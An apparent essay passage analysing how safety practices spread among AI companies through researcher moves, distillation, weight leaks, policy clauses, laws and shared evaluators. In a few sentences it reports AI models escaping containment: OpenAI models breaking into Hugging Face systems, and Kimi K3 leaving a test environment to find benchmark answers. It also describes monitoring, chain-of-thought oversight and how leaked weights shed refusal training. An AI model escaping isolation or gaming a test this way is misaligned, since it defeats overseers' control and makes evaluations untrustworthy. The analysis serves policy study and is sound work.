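The best-known moves of 2026 happened in June. Noam Shazeer, who co-led Google's Gemini models and co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most language models, left for OpenAI. Within days John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) lists what such researchers consider when choosing an employer: pay, computing power, the company's chances of leading the field, and whether its leaders will use that power responsibly. The last is at least close to a concern about safety. But when Nolan asked current and former DeepMind staff about the departures, they mentioned cash offers, low morale, frustration over Google's position in the race and the appeal of shares in companies that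 hadn't yet gone public. Some researchers also felt that product work had displaced the open-ended science they had joined to do.

People also leave Anthropic for ordinary reasons. Cat Wu, who led product work on its programming tool Claude Code, joined OpenAI in November 2026, just before Anthropic went public. According to TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*, Wu praised OpenAI's reach of more than a billion users and did not publicly criticize Anthropic. In 2025, Wu and a colleague left for another company, Cursor, but returned within two weeks.

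New companies lose people in the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that they often can't match the cash established companies offer. By August 2026, four co-founders of the start-up Thinking Machines had left within a year. Barret Zoph left Thinking Machines in January, rejoined OpenAI, and was leaving OpenAI again by June.

If moves like these are unrelated to people's attitudes to safety, the movers are roughly representative of the staff they leave, as the island model assumes. This holds even though they choose their employers carefully, as long as their reasons have nothing to do with safety.

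### People who move because of safety

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the founders left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders didn't take safety seriously enough and weren't trustworthy. Some also mentioned personal conflicts between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who now run Anthropic and OpenAI respectively. Most of Anthropic's early staff came from the community of people concerned about AI safety.

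Jan Leike's move in May 2024 fits the same pattern. He and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI systems more capable than people. Leike resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month to do nearly the same work. OpenAI disbanded the team. Lazzaro (2024), in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, took this as a sign that a reputation for safety could become important in recruiting.

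Departures of this kind lower the share of careful people in one company and raise it in another, but they offset ordinary mixing only if the sorting is strong enough. Take the two companies with 80% and 20% careful staff, and suppose that equally many people move in each direction. Suppose also that people in the 20% minority at each company are k times as likely to leave as their colleagues in the majority. If k is 1, the movers are a representative sample of the company they leave, and the gap between the companies narrows. If k is 4, half of the movers in each direction are careful, so each company gains as many careful people as it loses and the gap stays the same. If k is above 4, the gap widens. The threshold is also 4 if people move only from the careless company to the careful one, as long as the companies are the same size and the flow is small.

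Nobody has estimated k for AI companies. SignalFire attributes the lopsided flow towards Anthropic to the company's newness, the autonomy it gives researchers, flexible working and the popularity of its products with engineers. None of these reasons requires movers to be unusually careful, so the flow doesn't necessarily mean that k is high.

Later cases point in several directions:

| Person | Move | Likely effect on differences |
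|---|---|---|
| Joe Carlsmith | From the grant-maker Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, November 2025 | Wider |
| Andrea Vallone | From safety research at OpenAI to Anthropic's alignment team, January 2026 | Wider |
| Dylan Scandinaro | From safety work at Anthropic to OpenAI's head of preparedness, February 2026 | Narrower |
| Jacob Coxon | Resigned from Anthropic over the risk of human extinction, September 2026 | Narrower |

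The last column assumes that Anthropic is the more careful company, that these people are more careful than the average employee and that they keep their habits. Their reasons for moving are not all known. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described the move as a way to work on the character of Anthropic's model Claude, and discussed whether people focused on safety should work at such companies at all. Vallone had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users who show signs of emotional dependency, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Scandinaro took charge of OpenAI's preparations for severe risks and warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" when accepting the job, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. People who worry about safety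 may well prefer a company where they think more remains to be done, which would spread careful people across companies instead of concentrating them at the more careful ones.

Coxon resigned without joining another AI company. The resignation became a major public event (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #81*), and Coxon later spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters. But when a careful person leaves the industry, the share of careful people in it falls. Models in which cooperators leave defectors assume there is a better group to join, and people in AI don't agree on which company that would be. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

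A job in safety is also an imperfect sign of someone's later priorities. Lilian Weng was head of safety systems at OpenAI until 2024 and then co-founded Thinking Machines. In the summer of 2026 Weng was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI systems that help to build their successors, research that protesters outside Anthropic wanted to ban. Weng's successor, Johannes Heidecke, left in July 2026, when OpenAI placed its safety teams under a joint head of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) notes that this was the second such reorganisation in under two years. A single decision by a company can change the position of its safety staff more than a year of individual moves would.

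Companies also sort people when they hire. Anthropic gives every candidate a "culture interview". One applicant told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the interviewer had asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares became worthless. Two former employees said Anthropic added this question later. Amodei has reportedly worried that newer recruits come for the wrong reasons.

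Such screening could keep a company different even if it hires from everywhere. But it shares a weakness with Stark and colleagues' model, which requires cooperators to recognise one another without error. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching, and anyone can easily prepare for a question that circulates on an online forum. On that forum, one applicant recalled admitting that they would be unhappy if their shares became worthless, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. Later candidates who read this could give a different answer even if they feel the same way.

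### Whether newcomers keep their habits

Acculturation could preserve differences between companies even without sorting or screening. Rapid growth makes acculturation harder, because newcomers may find few established colleagues to learn from. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that half of Anthropic's employees have been there for less than about nine months. The company hasn't confirmed this, but it is plausible. A workforce that grows by 152% a year doubles in nine months, so half of the staff would have joined within that time even if nobody had left.

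The formula for conformity from research on acculturation shows how this might matter. Suppose that 80% of a company's established staff are careful, but only 40% of newcomers are when they arrive, and that conformity has the strength f = 2 used earlier. If newcomers make up 10% of the staff, 76% of all staff are careful, and someone who observes the whole company has a 91% probability of adopting the careful habit. If newcomers make up 60%, the share of careful staff falls to 56% and the probability to 62%. These numbers are invented, but three former Anthropic employees and two others familiar with the company told Nolan that it has at times struggled to hold on to its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 people. According to SignalFire's report for 2026, the leading AI companies increasingly resemble large technology companies in their mix of staff, especially in sales, marketing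 and design.

The best evidence on what people carry with them between companies comes from other industries. In their 2003 paper *Managing with Style*, Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed top managers who had worked for more than one large American company. Part of the difference in how companies invested, borrowed and organised themselves was associated with the individual managers. This doesn't prove that the managers caused it, since a board that wants to borrow more may hire a manager known for borrowing.

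Engineers have less authority, and what they transfer depends on the employer. In *Learning-by-Hiring*, also from 2003, Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu used patents to study engineers who moved from American companies to foreign ones. Knowledge from the old company was more likely to spread to the new one if the new employer was less tied to its existing approach, if the engineer's expertise was far from the employer's, and if the engineer worked outside the employer's core fields. By analogy, a safety researcher should have the most effect at a company that has no established way of doing safety work, and the least at one that already does a lot of it. That would make companies more alike by improving safety work at those that are behind.

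Some skills depend on the colleagues a person works with. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda found in 2008 that when star stock analysts changed employers, their performance dropped at once and stayed lower for at least five years. Those who brought teammates with them had no significant drop. Safety testing also depends on colleagues, as well as computing time and managers willing to wait for results, so one careful recruit may achieve little. But AI researchers sometimes move in groups. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked with Jumper on AlphaFold, followed him to Anthropic.

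*The Origins of Human Prosociality* (2018), by Patrick Francois, Thomas Fujiwara and Tanguy van Ypersele, came closest to testing cultural group selection among firms. People in firms that faced more competition trusted others more. Trust also rose in states where competition increased, and among people who moved to more competitive industries. In a laboratory experiment, assigning people to groups that faced stronger competition also increased their trust, which makes it less likely that trusting people simply choose competitive industries.

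The movers in that study changed their attitudes after they arrived, which supports acculturation. The result also fits the idea that competition between groups favours cooperation inside them. It does not show that fiercer competition makes AI companies safer, because trust among colleagues helps the firm that has it, while much of the benefit of a safety practice goes to people outside the company.

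These studies suggest that rank and numbers matter, although this is my interpretation and not a measurement. Ordinary recruits probably adapt to their employer more than they change it, while senior managers and groups that move together can bring practices with them. Scandinaro's move to lead a team is therefore more likely to affect OpenAI than dozens of moves by junior engineers. No study has measured whether researchers' moves between AI companies changed safety practice at either company. Such a study would need records of what teams did before and after the newcomers joined, which AI companies don't publish.

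### Influence without changing jobs

Researchers can also make companies more alike without changing jobs. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, Axios, October 2026) describes a few elite researchers who challenge executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed joint letters at important moments in their companies' dealings with the government, and more than 1,000 backed a petition called "pacing the frontier". When Coxon resigned and attacked Anthropic's safety practices, several colleagues who remained at the company publicly endorsed the criticism.

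Researchers have power largely because they could easily leave. Few people have their skills, and rivals would hire them at once. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. If so, a careless company loses staff and grows more slowly, which makes b larger. California's refusal to enforce non-competes strengthens the threat of leaving, since a researcher can start work at a rival the next day. Easy movement may therefore support a safety practice even if it also mixes the companies' staff.

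Researchers and other employees say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working with lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent-audit bill in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI attributes its positions to the rapid progress of its technology. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were also responding to a political backlash and trying to shape rules they now saw as inevitable. The day before Curi's report appeared, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a sign that the company's tolerance for dissent has limits.

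## Leaked model weights and shared safety methods

A company's work can reach its rivals even if all its researchers stay. Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Companies also read one another's research and can train their own models on a rival model's answers. Whoever copies a model may get only some of the safety practices used with the original.

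### Leaks, open releases and copied answers

In February 2023 Meta offered approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA language models. About a week later someone posted them on the online forum 4chan, where anyone could download them. That July, Meta itself published the weights of the next version, Llama 2. The French company Mistral had a smaller leak in January 2024, when an employee of one of its customers put an older model online.

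A company that publishes its weights, as Moonshot, DeepSeek and Mistral do, can first decide what the model should be unable or unwilling to do. A thief takes whatever is on the server, which may be a research model without the safety training a public release would have. OpenAI cites such unfinished models as one reason for its strict controls during research, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

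The big disputes of 2026 are about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, rather than about model weights. Distillation has been cheap for years. In March 2023, a Stanford team spent less than $600 to train the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The resulting model followed simple instructions much as OpenAI's model did.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation legitimate in general, since companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. But it accuses the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude.

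In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September, it accused seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude and attributed one operation, of 151 million exchanges, to Alibaba (ClawBeat, 2026, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*). Anthropic also described the use of stolen credit cards, and said some companies passed their own customers' requests to Claude without telling them. The same month, American agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting abilities from American models, and OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

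China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless. Its spokesperson said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that calling it an attack was a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang wrote about the June accusation (2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told them that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder".

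Both sides agree that distillation is common, but they disagree about whether these companies used false accounts and broke Anthropic's terms. A general defence of distillation doesn't settle that. Anthropic can count exchanges in its own logs, but it has to infer who was behind an account, and nobody else can repeat that inference without the logs. The number of exchanges also doesn't show how much the copier's model improved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't measure how much China's AI sector depends on distillation.

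### Which safety practices travel

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, an account of how it protects its models, from training through release. According to 日本時事新聞, the paper describes four layers: training the model to behave as its developers intend, isolating it from files and networks it doesn't need, blocking dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring what it does. Only the first is part of the weights. Companies apply the other three to the computers that run the model, so a copy on someone else's computers lacks them.

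| Safety practice | If someone copies the weights | If someone trains a model on the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training data | Travels | Travels in part, since answers can't contain what the model doesn't know |
| Training to refuse harmful requests | Travels, but the new holder can remove it | Travels only if the copier also collects refusals |
| Blocking of dangerous requests | Stays behind | Stays behind |
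| Monitoring | Stays behind | Stays behind |
| Limits on who may use the model | Stays behind | Stays behind |

The last column follows from how distillation works. The copier chooses what to ask the original model, and a company that wants its own model to program better will ask for programs. It has no use for refusals to help with weapons. Anthropic likewise expects that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. The copier could add safeguards, but it would have to pay for them.

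Training a model to refuse is also a weak protection once the weights are out, because the new holder can undo it with further training. Filtering the training data seems to hold up better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained small models on data from which they had removed texts relevant to biological weapons. These models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge much better than models with other safeguards did. But they could still use such information if someone supplied it with the question.

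Moonshot used data filtering for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it published in early November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training. It then measured the effect with an in-house test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
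| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the filtering | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The filtering raised the share of tasks the model failed from 9.5% to 19%. But this erased only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so the released model is still far better at hacking than K3.

The gap may also not hold firmly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more training, so the filtering presumably applied to the added training data and not to the data from which K3 first learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering from the start of training, so their result may not carry over.

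Moonshot said it didn't want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. The scores fit that aim, since the unfiltered version would have beaten DeepSeek's model and the released one doesn't. But how much that aim allows depends on what rivals have already published. If DeepSeek released a model that solved 95% of the tasks, Moonshot could release the unfiltered version without pushing those limits.

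### Ability without the developer's costs

Anthropic says that distillation lets competitors gain powerful abilities much faster and more cheaply than if they did the development work themselves. Anyone who runs a copy can also avoid the expense of safety measures such as monitoring. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

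Suppose that a new model is worth 100 to the company that develops it, that development costs 40 and that safety practices cost another 8. A copier gets a slightly worse model, worth 90, for a tenth of the development cost. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Company | Value of model | Development or copying | Safety | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 100 | 40 | 8 | 52 |
| Careless developer | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
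| Careful copier | 90 | 4 | 8 | 78 |
| Careless copier | 90 | 4 | 0 | 86 |

Safety leaves a company 8 worse off whether it develops or copies, and a careful copier does better than a careless developer. Copying therefore puts developers at a disadvantage, and it puts careful companies at a disadvantage only to the extent that they are the ones that get copied. A careful developer is 8 behind a careless developer and 34 behind a careless copier.

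At present, the companies being copied are probably the careful ones. The companies with the highest scores in the AI Safety Index also have some of the strongest models, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, all on Anthropic's list of copiers, score low. In the group selection models, copying then lowers b, the growth a company gains from being careful, even though customers and governments treat safety the same as before.

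One exception is protecting weights and watching for suspicious accounts, which preserves the advantage of the company that does it. That may be why 11 of the 12 safety policies METR compared include commitments to protect model weights. OpenAI now searches for users who try to copy its models using the models' answers, as well as users who misuse them for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

A leak can also increase the differences between companies while making a safety practice rarer. Suppose three companies have a powerful model and all of them monitor it, and then the weights leak to seven others that don't. Among companies with the model, the share that monitor it falls from 100% to 30%, while V_B rises from 0 to 0.21. Someone who measured only V_B might conclude that the prospects for group selection had improved. Group selection would have more variance to act on, but the companies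 without monitoring would have lower costs and might well be the ones that grow.

### Methods that companies give away

Publication can spread safety methods as easily as theft spreads AI capabilities. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and Google's AI laboratories published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They had people compare pairs of a model's actions, then trained the model to produce the kind that people preferred, so they didn't have to write down a goal for it. Developers later adapted the method to language models, and it became a standard way to make chatbots helpful and less harmful.

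The method spread partly because it makes a better product. Like machine harvesting in the vineyards, it pays for itself, so we can't infer from its success whether a practice that slows a company down would spread too. The method also spread through people as well as publication. Dario Amodei and Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper, later worked at Anthropic.

A more recent method may spread in the same way. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Tomek Korbak and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, argued that people can catch some bad intentions by reading what a model writes while it reasons. They warned that further training might make this writing less informative, and asked developers to track whether it does. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI now does this during training and before release. This fits the idea that joint research changes practice,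 but OpenAI researchers helped write the paper, so we can't say the company copied a rival.

In the summer of 2025, rivals OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Anthropic found OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than Claude to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused far fewer but made more mistakes. A company can ignore such results, but they give it reason to doubt that its own tests catch every weakness.

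The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives companies a permanent channel for sharing safety information. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of their models. None of the Chinese companies belonged to it then, and neither did xAI or Mistral. Sharing should make the members more alike, but if it improves their practices, it also widens the gap between them and everyone else, so the effect on V_B depends on which companies we count.

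Publishing a safety method saves other companies the work of inventing it, but they still have to do the work of using it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue a certain kind of training run on their most advanced models. Every rival can read the guidelines for free, but a company that follows them still needs people to write the documentation and managers who will delay a training run until the documentation is ready. We should expect free methods to spread fastest when most of the work was in inventing them.

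### Clauses that depend on rivals

Some safety policies explicitly allow a company to do less if its competitors do less. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a highly capable model before deploying it. But if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks in the world have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

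Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework has a vaguer version, under which its adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by someone at Anthropic, notes that the company's policy always allowed it to revise key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. Readers who thought the old pledge to pause was binding had missed this.

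Such clauses have a reasonable argument behind them, since a company protects few people by withholding a dangerous ability that anyone can already get from another company. But each company's decision also changes what is available, and so changes the standard the next company applies.

Clauses about competitors can also raise safety standards. *Time* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's new policy promised to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought that Anthropic was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The promise to delay has a gap, because if every company believes that it is level with or behind another, none has to wait.

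To see why the direction matters, suppose we could rate four companies' safeguards from 0 to 100, and the ratings start at 80, 80, 60 and 20.

| How companies respond to one another | Rating of all four in the end | Difference between companies |
|---|---|---|
| They mix, as in the island model | 60 | None |
| They move towards the least protective | 20 | None |
| They move towards the most protective | 80 | None |

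V_B falls to zero in every row, but the average ends up anywhere from 20 to 80. Random mixing leaves the average where it started, while copying the lowest or the highest company moves it. OpenAI's clause wouldn't let OpenAI drop all the way to 20, since it has to stay above the rival, but it could still drop a long way.

By retreating from their pledges to pause, the companies seem to be moving towards the least protective among them. Anthropic warned in its policy that if one developer paused and others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). That may be right about speed, but a company that drops its pledge for this reason also lets those developers set the standard for safety.

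Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. OpenAI's conduct since then is a partial counterexample. After a research model reached the internet through a fault in its isolation, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, without waiting for a rival to stop first. OpenAI says the decision hurt it competitively, though an eleven-day halt to repair a known fault would hurt a company much less than an open-ended pause.

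In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Under its November document, *Managing frontier AI risk*, moving a model from research to internal use, and then to release, depends on a review of the model and its safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞, that review doesn't consider what rivals have released. That would be stricter than the 2025 clause, but the document describes the company's controls and doesn't by itself repeal the clause.

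On November 30, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove at each threshold that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argues, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge, that a developer that holds back alone falls behind its competitors. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold lies or what a company would have to show to pass it.

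### Laws, evaluators and shared alarms

Companies can become more alike without copying each other at all, for example because they face the same law.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company's practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It treats the "catastrophic" risks of the Californian law and the "systemic" risks of the European one as a single category. Any other company that writes for both laws will probably produce something similar, even if it never reads OpenAI's version.

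Law can't be the whole explanation. Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. SB 53, which requires large developers to publish such a policy, took effect only in January 2026. It seems more likely that legislators adopted what the leading companies were already doing. Many of the later policies may exist because sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish them.

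Law may still explain why practices don't disappear. A company can drop a voluntary policy whenever it likes, but a company covered by SB 53 can't simply stop publishing its policy, though it can change what it promises there. OpenAI notes that its *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that go beyond the legal requirements, and competition could still lead it to drop those.

Shared evaluators are another possible cause. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Apollo Research and METR have also tested models for Anthropic. If an evaluator asks every company the same questions, the companies will prepare for them in the same way. This could improve practice throughout the industry, but it could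 also lead every company to neglect anything the evaluators overlook.

Companies also react to the same kinds of incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a security test and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. OpenAI responded by disconnecting its training from the internet and increasing its monitoring, while Moonshot responded by filtering data.

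Their business models can explain the difference. A company that gives its weights away can't monitor what people do with them, while OpenAI can monitor its most capable models because it keeps them on its own computers. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) links Moonshot's decision to growing fears of AI-powered hacking. Every developer faces those fears, but similar pressures need not make companies more alike.

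### Data that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about who adopts a practice and when:

| Cause | Who adopts the practice | When |
|---|---|---|
| Copying of a rival's method | Companies that can use the method, whatever law they are under | After the rival publishes it, often with similar wording or details |
| Researchers who change jobs | Companies that hired people from earlier adopters | After the newcomers arrive |
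| Common law | Companies above the law's thresholds | Shortly before the law takes effect |
| Common evaluator | Clients of the same evaluator | After the evaluator introduces a test |
| Shared alarm or equal incentives | Companies with similar products | Soon after the event, with independently chosen details |

Comparing companies that the law covers with companies that it doesn't would help show the law's effect. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to TensorFeed's *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework compliance era*. Suppose three of six covered companies followed a practice before the law and five did afterwards, while the number among three uncovered companies rose from one to two. Both shares rose by 33 percentage points, so the law would seem to have had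 no effect. But one company accounts for the whole change in the uncovered group, and with so few companies the result could easily be chance.

The EU's code of practice allows a similar comparison, because Meta refused to sign it in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. If the code changes behaviour, the signatories should become more like one another than like Meta. But companies chose whether to sign, and those that already met most of the requirements had the least reason to refuse, so the signatories may have been alike already.

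All these comparisons need records of what companies do, because written rules are an unreliable guide. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI announced in August that it would halt a process if its staff couldn't confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert was a false alarm. When the research model reached the internet on September 20, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to check three minutes later, but OpenAI stopped the work only after two and a half hours. The rule may not have been fully in force yet. Either way, a researcher who compared only announcements would have recorded the practice as adopted in August.

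Outsiders can more easily check practices that leave traces in published weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's frank account of how it reduced its model's hacking ability unusual for a launch. That account gives the practice a clear starting date. Anyone with enough computing power can test whether the next open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral also have hacking scores well below what their programming skill would predict. If the gap appears in models from companies under different laws, and their developers describe filtering much as Moonshot did, copying would be the most likely explanation. If hacking scores keep rising along with programming scores, Moonshot's rivals haven't followed, and Moonshot's own aim would then allow it to filter less.
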